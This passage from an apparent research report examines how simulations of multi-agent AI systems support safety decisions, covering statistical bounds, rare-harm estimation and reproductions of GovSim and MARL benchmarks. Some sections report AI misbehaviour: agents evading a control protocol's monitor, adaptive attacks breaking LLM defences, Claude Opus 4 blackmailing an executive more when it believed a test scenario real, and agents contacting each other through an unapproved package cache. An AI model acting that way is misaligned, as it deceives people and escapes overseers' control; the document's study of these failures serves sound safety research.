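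The upper bound is a pessimistic value, and treating it as the best estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one safety measure has eight clean runs, and another has 100 runs of which 20 contain a harm. Their upper bounds are 31% and about 28%, so a company that compared bounds would choose the measure that fails in a fifth of its runs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that conservative bounds can cause this kind of mistake and recommend a prior based on what people know. They also point out that priors meant to express ignorance can give different answers. After eight clean runs, a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives a 10% chance of harm in the next run, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 5.6%.

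### The limits of testing for very rare harms

Showing that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 runs with no recorded harms. A three-day run of CoordX World costs roughly $21, so 3,000 runs would cost about $63,000. A bound of one in a million would cost about $63 million.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) notes that 10,000 cars would take only six weeks, but that many cars would already be a large deployment.

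These figures assume no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet of 100 would need 400 years to drive. By 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death, which is compatible with a death rate 200 times that of human drivers.

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly four million miles without one would be enough to test the injury rate. Researchers could similarly count near misses in a simulation, but these are evidence about disasters only if both have the same causes.

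Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already made a more general argument. One requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

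t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years. Similarly, if all rates of harm were equally plausible beforehand, eight simulation runs without harm give a 53% chance that the next eight will also be without harm.

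An observer who already has good reasons for confidence could need less testing. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues this against Kalra and Paddock, because cars are built with precautions that justify some confidence before the first mile. But the post adds that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand, and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

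Littlewood and Strigini examined several sources of prior confidence and found them all too weak for such extreme requirements. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all of eight earlier projects, the expected chance of success in the ninth is only 9/10. Backup systems help less than they seem to, because an input that is hard for one program is often hard for another. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful messages would together miss one in 10,000 only if their errors were independent, which is unlikely if both run on the same language model.

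*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisited the argument after faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. It concluded that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the program that decides whether an outcome counts as a failure.

Suppose the fine is equally likely to prevent all collusion or to let sellers collude in 10% of runs. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the detection program can't recognise collusion at all. After 100 clean runs, the probability that the fine doesn't work is about 4.8%, and a million more clean runs would hardly change it. Reducing it further would require testing the detection program, for example on sellers scripted to collude.

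### Estimating rare harms with fewer runs

Several methods need far fewer runs than waiting for a harm to happen, but each relies on some knowledge of how the harm arises.

Importance sampling makes the conditions for a harm more common and then corrects for this. Suppose a payment failure occurs in one market run in 1,000 and sometimes triggers mass fraud. The researchers carry out 100 runs and make the payment failure happen in half of them. Mass fraud follows in 30 of those 50 runs and in none of the others. Each run with a payment failure gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the experiment, or 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated probability of mass fraud is then

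30 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.0006

or 6 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 1,700 runs to produce even one case on average.

This estimate is reliable only if payment failures are the main cause of mass fraud. None of the 50 runs without a payment failure had mass fraud, but the true rate in such runs could still be as high as 5.8%, almost 100 times the estimate. Importance sampling can badly underestimate a harm if the researchers haven't thought of its most common cause.

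The method also requires knowing the real probability of everything the researchers change. This is easy for events the simulator draws at random, but much harder for the behaviour of LLM agents. If researchers change a prompt to make lies more likely, the correct weight depends on the probability of every token under both prompts. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities. Over a long conversation, the weights can also vary so much that a few runs determine the whole estimate.

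Multilevel splitting divides the path to a harm into stages. Suppose mass fraud means 100 false descriptions in a run. The researchers start 200 runs, and 20 of them reach 25 false descriptions. They save those 20 runs at that point, make ten copies of each and continue the copies with new random choices. Of these 200 copies, 20 reach 50 false descriptions. They make ten copies of each of those, and 20 of the new copies reach 100. The estimated probability of mass fraud is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method produced 20 cases of mass fraud from 600 partial runs, whereas ordinary simulation would have needed about 20,000 complete runs.

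Splitting works only if the program can save everything that affects the future, including the agents' memories and, in MARL, their networks. Splitting also needs a measure of progress towards the harm. If mass fraud tends to break out suddenly in a calm market, the researchers will usually have dropped the relevant runs before it happens. Many of the 20 cases may descend from the same early run, so they are not independent, and the researchers have to repeat the whole procedure several times to calculate an interval.

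In adversarial search, researchers look for a harm directly by trying different prompts, agent profiles or starting conditions and building on those that come closest to a failure. Finding the harm once shows that it is possible, but researchers cannot tell how likely it is in normal use unless they also know how often such conditions occur.

A failed search for attacks is evidence only about the kinds of attack the researchers tried. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others on 12 defences for language models. In the original reports, almost no attacks succeeded against most of the defences, but stronger attacks designed against them got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

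### When the rules make a harm impossible

CoordX World's strict condition had no crimes in eight runs (three runs in the first study and five in the second) because its rules blocked them. A crime in this world is a call to one of four tools, which punch or intimidate an agent, steal credits or set fire to a building. A set of rules called an action type checked every call before it reached the simulation engine and blocked all four tools. The study counts a crime only if the engine carries out the call, so the count would have been zero even in 8,000 runs. If the agents had been able to commit crimes and had chosen not to, the true rate could be as high as 31% of runs, but that bound doesn't apply to a result built into the simulator.

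In the first study, the absence of crime was nevertheless part of a preregistered hypothesis. Hyland-Wood and colleagues handled this better in the fourth study, where they listed such outcomes separately as checks they expected to pass by design. If a check had failed, they would have treated the runs as an invalid test. The comparison between the dishonest host and the shared record falls into this category because they scripted the host's cheating, and under the shared record, a crime could not happen unless the other organisations admitted it.

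Their two hypotheses in the fourth study were about how the agents would react, and both were wrong. They expected victims to report fewer crimes once the dishonest host had ignored their reports. Instead, complaints from the two honest organisations rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second. They also expected these agents to retaliate, but the agents attempted about as many crimes against the host's agents as they did under an honest host (5 and 6). These results are more informative than the zeros because the runs could have contradicted the hypotheses.

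The action type also leaves much uncertain. One of the three strict worlds in the first study collapsed, with seven of its ten agents dead from lack of energy. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that agents in that study often stopped recharging even though they had credits to pay for it. After changes to the economy, none of the five strict worlds in the second study collapsed. This zero is a real count, but it is compatible with a collapse rate of up to 45%.

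Agents can also switch to harmful actions that the rules still permit. In one run with a crime budget, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. A single run can't show how often this happens, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues reasonably conclude that an action type has to cover every harmful action, not only the most common one.

Harmful messages are a larger gap. Agents in the strict condition could still insult or mislead each other, or conspire against a third agent. The study didn't measure any of this, so its results don't show whether these harms occurred.

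The gate could also fail. The action type refused 124 attempts in the eight strict runs, 109 of them by Anchor, but this doesn't justify a bound of 3/124, or 2.4%, on its failure rate. The check depends on which tool an agent calls, so 124 calls to the same few tools are closer to a handful of tests repeated many times. The agents also had no way to attack the protocol, the engine or the action type. Even a mathematical proof would leave some doubt, because a proof applies to a formal description of a system, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, and the running software may differ from that description.

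Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, separate the guarantee from what remains uncertain. Their gate judges an action by its effects and not by its name. For example, it may let an agent read a secret file and let it send data over the network, but refuse a program that sends the secret. They prove that the probability of an agent ever exceeding its permissions is at most

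δ<sub>verifier</sub> + δ<sub>software</sub> + δ<sub>cryptography</sub>

These are the probabilities that the gate misjudges an effect, that the agent bypasses the gate, and that someone breaks the cryptography protecting the rules. Nothing the agent learns can raise this limit.

Qin and colleagues then tested the gate with 32 attacks. A version that blocked forbidden names let 75% of them through, and the strongest version let none through. This last zero is a count from only 32 attacks, so the true success rate could be as high as 9% even if they were a random sample of what agents would try. Test attacks are rarely a random sample, so the true rate could be higher.

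### Results that follow from the equations

A simulator's equations can determine a result just as firmly as a refused tool. In the CMAG experiment, de Curtò and de Zarzà define autonomy as

A = 1 − 0.18 × (average of exposure × susceptibility)

where susceptibility is how strongly influence affects an agent. CMAG directly lowers exposure, so autonomy rises by definition. We can almost reproduce the published autonomy scores from average exposure alone, by giving every agent the population's average susceptibility of 0.55:

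| Method | Average exposure | Autonomy from the formula | Published autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMAG | 0.135 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Plain filter | 0.370 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| Unconstrained | 1.235 | 0.878 | 0.867 |

The trade-off between cooperation and autonomy comes from the equations too, because exposure multiplied by susceptibility also raises an agent's chance of cooperating. The runs show the size of the trade-off under these settings, but they couldn't have shown that more influence leaves agents more autonomous.

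The coefficient of 0.18 also determines which method scores highest. If it were 0.09 and the agents behaved the same way, the Ethical Cooperation Score would be about 0.749 for the plain filter and 0.747 for CMAG, so CMAG would lose its small lead. De Curtò and de Zarzà varied four other settings and report that the three methods always ranked in the same order, but they did not vary this coefficient. The coefficient needs a justification from outside the simulation, such as evidence on how much a given amount of persuasion reduces people's ability to decide for themselves.

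SWARM's harm charge is an even clearer case. Aiersilan and Savitt made agents pay a share ρ of the expected harm from each interaction:

| Share of harm charged (ρ) | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 262.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 229.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 163.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 97.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 31.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | −67.51 |

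Toxicity and its standard deviation are the same to four decimal places at all six levels. If the charge had changed the agents' behaviour even slightly, some of these digits would almost certainly differ. The charge appears only in the payoff formula, which subtracts ρ(1 − p)h from each agent's payoff. Here p is again the probability that the interaction was beneficial, which doesn't depend on payoffs, and h is the size of the harm. The scripted agents don't change their behaviour when their payoffs fall, so the same seeds produce the same interactions at every level of the charge.

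The straight line 262.14 − 329.65ρ matches all six published welfare values to within 0.01. The first two rows predict the other four fairly closely, so the runs behind those four added almost no information.

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their agents can't adapt, but their abstract presents the result, that welfare fell while toxicity stayed the same, as an observation about governance. A more accurate description is that a charge on harm can't reduce harm among agents that ignore costs. In their companion experiment, toxicity fell by 34% once the rule for accepting interactions could adapt, which shows how much the assumption matters. Part of that fall may follow from the definitions, because toxicity is an average over accepted interactions, and a rule that rejects the worst ones automatically lowers it.

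### What built-in results can still teach

Runs with a predetermined outcome are useful for testing the software. A single crime in the strict condition would have revealed a fault in the gate, and a bend in SWARM's welfare line would have suggested an error in the code for the charge. One or a few runs are often enough for this. A significance test would add nothing, because it estimates how easily chance could have produced a difference, and here the rules made the difference certain.

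They can also show what a set of assumptions implies, which isn't always obvious in advance. Someone who plans to charge scripted trading programs for the harm they cause could learn from SWARM that the charge will reduce welfare without preventing any of that harm.

The outcomes that the rules don't determine are often the most interesting part of such runs. In the first CoordX World study, the gate refused 75, 9 and 3 attempted crimes in the three strict runs, and no crimes occurred in any of them. The agents therefore differed greatly in how often they tried to break the rules. This matters if the gate is imperfect. If it let one attempt in 100 through at random, a run with 75 attempts would have a 53% chance of at least one crime, compared with 3% for a run with three.

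Researchers can check whether a result is built into the simulator by replacing the agents with ones that act at random. The strict condition would still have no crimes, and SWARM's toxicity would still be identical at every level of the charge, though probably not at 0.3150. The rise in complaints against the dishonest host would probably disappear, because it depended on how the agents responded to what happened to them.

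## Which published results could be reproduced

Only someone with a working copy of the simulator can replace its agents with random ones. Other researchers often have only the paper, sometimes with code that no longer runs. A published result they can't reproduce is a weak basis for a safety decision, and multi-agent research has a mixed record on reproducibility.

### Rerunning, re-implementing and testing in new conditions

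The simplest reproduction is to rerun the original code. If the second-hand market simulation is deterministic, a rerun with the same seeds should give the same ten counts of false descriptions, which would show that the published numbers came from that code. Rerunning it with new seeds would also show whether the result depended on luck.

Researchers can also write a new program from the description in the paper. If the new results match the published ones, that suggests that the paper mentions everything that matters and that the original result doesn't come from a bug. Researchers can also test the claim in new conditions, for example with another language model, to find out how widely it holds. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) calls exact repetition "repeatability", new work with the existing code "reproducibility" and independent re-implementation "replicability",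 but usage varies.

A failed rerun points to a problem with the software or the published numbers. A failed re-implementation is harder to interpret, because the paper may have left out a detail or either program may have a bug. If a claim fails only in new conditions, the original result may still be correct, but it applies more narrowly than people thought.

Reproductions can also fail by chance. Suppose somebody repeats the market experiment with ten new runs. The fine prevented five false descriptions per run the first time, and the 95% prediction interval for the second estimate is

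5 ± 2.31 × 4.06 × √(2/5 + 2/5)

or about −3 to 13. A repeat in which the fine seemed to add two false descriptions per run would therefore not contradict the first experiment. Nor would a repeat without a significant result be a failure, since an experiment of this size usually misses an effect of five.

### Missing details in reinforcement learning papers

Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, so anyone who repeats those experiments and gets a different result can't tell whether it contradicts the original or is noise.

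The survey also compared the scores that different papers reported for QMIX on the same StarCraft maps, and some differed widely. On the map MMM2, differences in environment version and training length explained part of the gap, but papers that matched on these and every other reported detail still reported different scores. Gorsane and colleagues attribute this to details that the papers left out. That is plausible, since tuning alone can take QMIX from failing to nearly perfect scores on some maps, though chance probably contributed too.

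Researchers usually pause training at regular intervals to test their agents in a number of battles, but many papers also left out both the interval and the number. Suppose a policy wins 80% of its battles and is tested 20 times, with 32 battles per test. The average of the 20 tests will be close to 80%, but the best will usually be above 90%. One paper could report the average and another the best for the same policy.

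Singh and colleagues extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little improvement. The share of papers that stated the number of test runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, though with so few papers the fall could be chance. About a third still seem to have given no measure of spread. QMIX scores still varied greatly between papers, except on maps that newer algorithms win easily.

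Reported improvements over older methods can disappear when researchers re-implement those methods carefully. The simple baselines in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* matched or beat the best published results on 35 of 47 datasets.

### The OpenSpiel reproductions

OpenSpiel is a free library of games with its own versions of well-known learning algorithms. Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, compared these versions with the original papers, mostly on two tiny forms of poker, Kuhn and Leduc. These games are small enough for a program to calculate exactly how much each player would gain by switching to the best reply to the opponent's strategy. The average of these gains is the exploitability, which is zero when neither player can improve.

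| Algorithm | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), fictitious play | Worked with the default settings |
| Regression CFR | Beat the original after a search for a better learning rate |
| Deep CFR, neural fictitious self-play | Matched or slightly beat the published results |
| Exploitability descent | Matched in Kuhn poker, but the neural network version failed in larger games |
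| Policy-space response oracles | Similar curves, but not an exact match for every variant |
| Policy gradient methods | Similar final results, but different learning curves |
| Neural replicator dynamics | Close, but slightly worse than the original |

This is a fairly good record, but the criterion was generous. Walton and Lisy aimed to match or exceed the published performance, and for most algorithms they searched for settings that would do so. Their results show that the algorithms can reach the published level, but not that the published settings are enough to reach it. They also had to read some target values off graphs because the papers gave no exact numbers.

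Walton and Lisy found several differences in the code. The original regression CFR used decision trees where OpenSpiel uses a neural network, and the example code for exploitability descent had a small bug. It is still unclear why exploitability descent failed in larger games. The version that stores a separate value for every situation worked as expected, while the neural network version sometimes didn't improve at all. They suspect that OpenSpiel's version takes too few learning steps between opponent updates, but they didn't test this.

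### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

A result can be reproducible without supporting the conclusion researchers drew from it. SMAC, a set of StarCraft battles, was designed to test whether agents can coordinate when each sees only part of the battle. But every battle on a given map started with the same units in the same places, so agents could succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

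Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this in *SMACv2* with agents that could see only their own ID number and the time step. On several maps, these agents won as often as agents with normal vision, and on others they won less often but still did well. They never learned a good policy on only four maps. Three of those were the hard maps on which tuning had greatly improved QMIX, so this shortcut doesn't explain that improvement.

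The same thing could happen in a safety simulation. If the second-hand market checked the same sales in every run, trained sellers could learn to be honest only in those sales. The fine would look very effective, and reruns would give the same result, but the sellers would go back to lying as soon as the schedule of checks changed.

Ellis and colleagues' new version, SMACv2, randomizes the units and starting positions in each battle, and blind agents no longer succeed. It can also expose methods that depend on fixed battles. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports gains on the original SMAC that did not carry over to short training runs on SMACv2. The paper suggests that fixed scenarios suit its method because it sees the same units repeatedly, but longer training might also have helped.

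Other benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. *Probing Dec-pomdp Reasoning In Cooperative MARL* examined 37 scenarios from five benchmarks meant to require agents to reason about what they can't see. In over half of the scenarios, agents that reacted only to their current observation did as well as agents with memory.

Safety properties can also hold only under narrow conditions. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that policies may cope with random errors in every agent's actions but still fail when a single agent receives noisy observations.

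### Reporting in 2026

Recent MARL papers vary a lot in how much they make available. NeurIPS requires a reasonable way to reproduce results but doesn't require code. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, answers "yes" to the conference's reproducibility question because its appendices list the implementation details and settings. That may be enough, but the QMIX results show that such lists can easily omit something important.

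*MAGIC* (2026) uses five seeds and reports standard deviations or shaded bands, an improvement on the third of older papers that report no measure of spread. But shared code can pass on mistakes. For example, a sample function in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the standard error by 1.96 by default, although the correct multiplier for a 95% confidence interval with five seeds is 2.78.

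*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) provides software that covers every step from training to the final figures. All 25,708 training runs in its main evaluation finished without crashing, so a crash when repeating them suggests a problem in the new setup. A run can finish without having learned properly, and the paper labels such runs separately.

*Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* ran its experiments on SMACv2 but kept the old SMAC map names. Its win rates therefore can't be compared directly with older ones for the same map name, because the tasks are different.

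### GovSim: the effect held, but the explanation didn't

Among simulations with LLM agents, GovSim has been checked unusually thoroughly, with at least three published reproductions. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), which introduced GovSim, gave five agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see each other's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if fewer than five tons are left. Starting from a full lake, the agents can therefore catch 10 tons each per month forever. The game lasts 12 months, and most groups overfished long before the end.

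Piatti et al. concluded that only the largest models could sustain the lake. They also found that groups survived longer with a prompt based on universalization, the principle of asking "what if everybody did this?"

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse*", set out to rerun the code, but the setup files didn't work and the software it relied on was out of date. Piatti et al. repaired the files after hearing about the problem. Curvo and colleagues then ran eight of the original models and several new ones, with three runs per setting. They also wrote a new version of the game, in which the agents share a house and have to remove rubbish before it becomes unlivable. These are the average numbers of months that the groups survived:

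| Model | Fishing | Fishing with the prompt | Rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini (new) | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The first two columns support both original claims. Three runs is a very small sample, since surviving all three is compatible with a true survival rate as low as 37%. But with the prompt, four different models went from collapsing early to surviving in every run, which is hard to explain by chance.

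The prompt probably helps mainly by giving agents a specific limit, though, rather than through the principle it is named after. It tells them that the fish will decline if everyone takes more than a stated number. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed that the prompt helps but found that most of the benefit came from that number. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, similarly found that older models benefit a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones cope better without them.

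One of Curvo and colleagues' results fits this explanation. GPT-4o agents survived with or without the prompt, but each caught 71 tons without it and 116 with it, out of a possible 120. An appeal to restraint is unlikely to make them catch more fish, but knowing the safe limit could. The same principle might therefore help little where nobody knows the safe limit.

Silverio et al. found that a recent small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource. This doesn't contradict the original finding about large models, which concerned the models of 2024, but it shows that a model doesn't have to be large to sustain the resource.

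The rubbish game is a bigger problem for the claim, because it is mathematically equivalent to the fishing game. Eight models that failed at fishing also played the rubbish game, and five of them survived every run of it. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents, like people, try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. But the agents discussed taking turns with the rubbish, which they never did with fishing, so they may have copied how people share household chores. Either way, a failure at fishing doesn't show that a model can't cooperate.

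The mix of models also affected survival. Groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents always survived, but groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four GPT-4-turbo agents collapsed after 3.7 months on average. When the other four agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, the group lasted all 12 months.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used a modified version of the fishery to test a new intervention in which agents write their own laws as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted to the end without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, based on 40 runs per condition across eight newer models. The p-value was 0.035 before correction for six tests and 0.21 after. Rehm nevertheless claims in the abstract that self-rule helps, so this claim needs its own reproduction.

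Reproductions of negotiation games have also raised doubts about what the games measure. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* (Garcia et al., 2025) found that in many scenarios a single agent did about as well as several agents negotiating. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games* (Pollo et al., 2025) found weaknesses in a negotiation benchmark's ablations and in how it detects information leaks.

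### Rebuilding Emergence World

On October 30, 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked Emergence AI for the unpublished engine of Emergence World. They had received no reply when they finished their paper a month later. They worked from the released material, which lacked many of the rules. For example, the original paper mentions 20 types of relationship but names only four. They found 14 types in the logs and took two more from the documentation.

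To save money, they also made the simulated world's time-based rules five times faster to fit their shorter runs, so an agent's energy ran out in six simulated hours. They also switched to a newer Grok model.

In the first two pilot runs, every agent died from lack of energy. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then added paid work, and later raised the rewards for crime and made it easier for agents to recharge, until the town behaved like the violent Grok world. In their introduction, they say they verified the match by reproducing the original results. But they had adjusted the town to produce that match, so it isn't independent evidence that the original results were right. Elsewhere, they more accurately describe their work as "a re-implementation, not a replication".

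A better test would be to stop adjusting the town and run it with the other models from Emergence World. If the Claude agents were peaceful and the Gemini agents survived while committing many crimes, the rebuilt town would have reproduced results its designers hadn't tuned it to produce. One small result already comes close to this, because the failure to recharge that killed agents in the rebuilt town's first study also appears in the original logs.

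The rebuilt town is still useful for comparing safety measures with each other, because all conditions share the same changes.

### Why reproductions fail and what would help

| Cause | Example | What helps | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details | QMIX papers that don't say how they tested their agents | Full code and the exact commands | Choices that researchers made before the final version |
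| Differences in code | Decision trees in one program, a neural network in another | The original code | Bugs in the original code |
| Software versions | GovSim's outdated setup | A list of exact versions, or a saved copy of the whole system | Old software may not run on new hardware |
| Withdrawn models | The Grok model in Emergence World | Models that anyone can download and keep | Closed models |
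| Selective reporting | Results from only the most favorable maps | Registered plans and data from every run | Runs that nobody recorded |

Publishing code is the most obvious remedy, but code often stops working when nobody maintains it. Open RL Benchmark addresses this by storing the settings, software versions, seed and exact command for each of nearly 25,000 training runs. A tool generates the commands needed to repeat some of these runs. However, rerunning the same code also repeats its bugs, so an independent re-implementation is still worthwhile for important results.

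Raw data from each run lets others check the analysis without repeating the experiment. Gorsane and colleagues could reanalyze the original SMAC results only because the benchmark's creators had published their raw data. Without it, researchers have to rely on graphs. Huang and colleagues found that the shaded band around a learning curve can show a standard deviation, half a standard deviation, the full range or a confidence interval, and some papers don't say which.

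Even raw scores aren't always enough to establish what a reproduction of GovSim found. Curvo and colleagues write that the prompt helped the smaller of two Qwen models more than the larger one, but their tables show the opposite. The full records of those runs would show which is right.

Complete logs also let others measure the outcome differently. *Rollout Cards* (2026) rescored saved results from several benchmarks and found that changing only the scoring rules could move a score by 20.9 percentage points, and sometimes reversed the ranking of leading models. It proposes that researchers publish each run's record with the scoring rules and a list of anything they left out. In the second-hand market, such records would let someone look for technically true but misleading descriptions, which the original count ignores.

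Withdrawn models are the hardest problem in reproducing LLM simulations. Researchers can name the exact version of a closed model, but they can't stop the provider from retiring it. If they save every prompt and reply, others can replay the run and check the simulator's code. But a replay works only if the agents receive exactly the same prompts, so it can't test a new intervention or a new seed. For that, researchers need at least some runs on a model that anyone can download, so that others can still test the main finding on that model if the closed one disappears.

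Researchers can still publish only the runs they like. To guard against this, Hyland-Wood and colleagues registered the seeds before the main runs of each study and published every run, including 16 pilots. If they had left out a run, readers could have seen which seed was missing.

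## What evidence should precede deployment

A complete record of every run lets other researchers confirm what happened in a simulator. But no number of simulated runs can establish how real sellers and their agents will respond to fines for dishonesty, and a company needs to know that before it imposes fines in a real market.

### Why more runs don't narrow the real-world interval

Let R be the fine's effect in the real market, S its average effect in the simulator, and E the estimate from the runs that somebody has carried out. As a guide to the real market, the estimate has an error of

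E − R = (E − S) + (S − R)

Running a simulation more times reduces sampling error but not the error of the simulator itself. In its handbook on simulations, NASA (2026) uses "aleatory uncertainty" for a system's inherent variability and "epistemic uncertainty" for the limitations and imperfections of the model.

A confidence interval from simulation covers only the first part. Suppose simulators of this kind typically miss the real effect by three false descriptions per run (one standard deviation), as often in one direction as in the other. If the measured effect of the fine stayed at five however many runs the researchers added, the 95% intervals would be:

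| Runs per condition | Effect in the simulator | Effect in the real market |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 to 7.5 | −1.4 to 11.4 |
| 100 | 3.9 to 6.1 | −1.0 to 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 to 5.1 | −0.9 to 10.9 |

The probability that the fine increases false descriptions in the real market is about 6% with 20 runs per condition and still about 5% with 10,000.

These figures depend mostly on the assumed error of three, which can't be estimated by running the simulator more times. Researchers could estimate it from earlier interventions tested both in simulation and in practice, much as they calculate a prediction interval for a new configuration. If simulators usually exaggerated benefits, they would also have to shift the estimated benefit towards zero.

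### Why results fail to transfer

Deployed agents may run on different models from those in the simulation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of a 2026 security incident in which the model involved began the attack again 83% of the time, while newer Claude models did so 0% to 13% of the time. The same safeguard could therefore look essential when tested on the first model but almost pointless when tested on the newer ones.

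Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose Grok agents as the worst case. Testing on the worst case works for a gate that blocks crimes regardless of which agents attempt them. It works less well for sanctions, which depend on how agents react, so a sanction's success or failure with Grok agents might not carry over to other agents.

The other agents in the population matter too. Based on their mixed world, Akkil and colleagues argue that safety analysis should cover the whole deployed system, including its population, its environment and the feedback between them. A company that accepts this would have to test the mix of agents it expects and retest when the mix changes.

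Agents can also adapt to a rule. In another experiment that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite, a control system asked a model again when its action looked suspicious and left critical actions to a more trusted model. This raised a measure of safety from 50% to 96%. Attackers gained substantially if they knew when the system would ask again or could simulate its monitor, though leaving critical actions to the trusted model still worked. Sellers in the simulated second-hand market have 100 rounds to find a way around the fine, while the owners of selling agents in a real market have months and can rewrite prompts, switch models or open new accounts.

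A simulated seller can open a new account only if the simulator includes that action. NASA warns that a model's omissions can matter as much as its contents. In one of the 2026 incidents that Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe, OpenAI agents met through a shared package cache, a store of software components. A simulator that included only the approved channels would have missed this contact.

Emergence World reduces this problem with its large set of tools, live news and weather, and agents that can write new tools. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, its makers call it the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. But a varied environment isn't necessarily accurate, and showing its accuracy would require a comparison with real groups of agents. Akkil and colleagues also acknowledge that the live data makes the causes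 of behaviour harder to isolate.

Harm is also harder to measure outside the simulator. The simulated market has a list of broken goods, but a real company may see only complaints. Suppose a fine reduces false descriptions from 15 to 10, but buyers report 60% of them instead of 40% because complaints now have consequences. The company receives six complaints either way and wrongly concludes that the fine did nothing.

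The second CoordX World study shows that the number of reported crimes can be a misleading measure of crime. Victims reported 43 of 267 crimes when proof depended on chance, and 11 of 260 when it came from the signed record, so reports fell by three-quarters while crime barely changed. The baseline had only three reports for 191 crimes, so by this measure it would have looked much safer than either sanction condition. A language model that scores deception can cause similar errors if real messages differ from those researchers checked it on.

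Finally, agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. These runs may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. Recognising a test could also make agents behave worse in a simulated town, where those given a tool called "arson_building" may treat crime as part of a game.

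### How other fields decide whether to trust a simulation

Engineers have long had to make decisions based on simulations they can't fully check. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of reviews that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It contains 43 requirements, and how strictly a project should follow them depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and how much the decision relies on the simulation.

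| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| Significant | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Minor | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A "high" rating marks a clear candidate for following the whole standard. With a "medium" rating, managers and NASA's technical authority decide, and a "low" rating means there is no critical need. The simulation's influence is "controlling" when there is no other evidence, and "minor" when some test data exist from the real system in its real environment.

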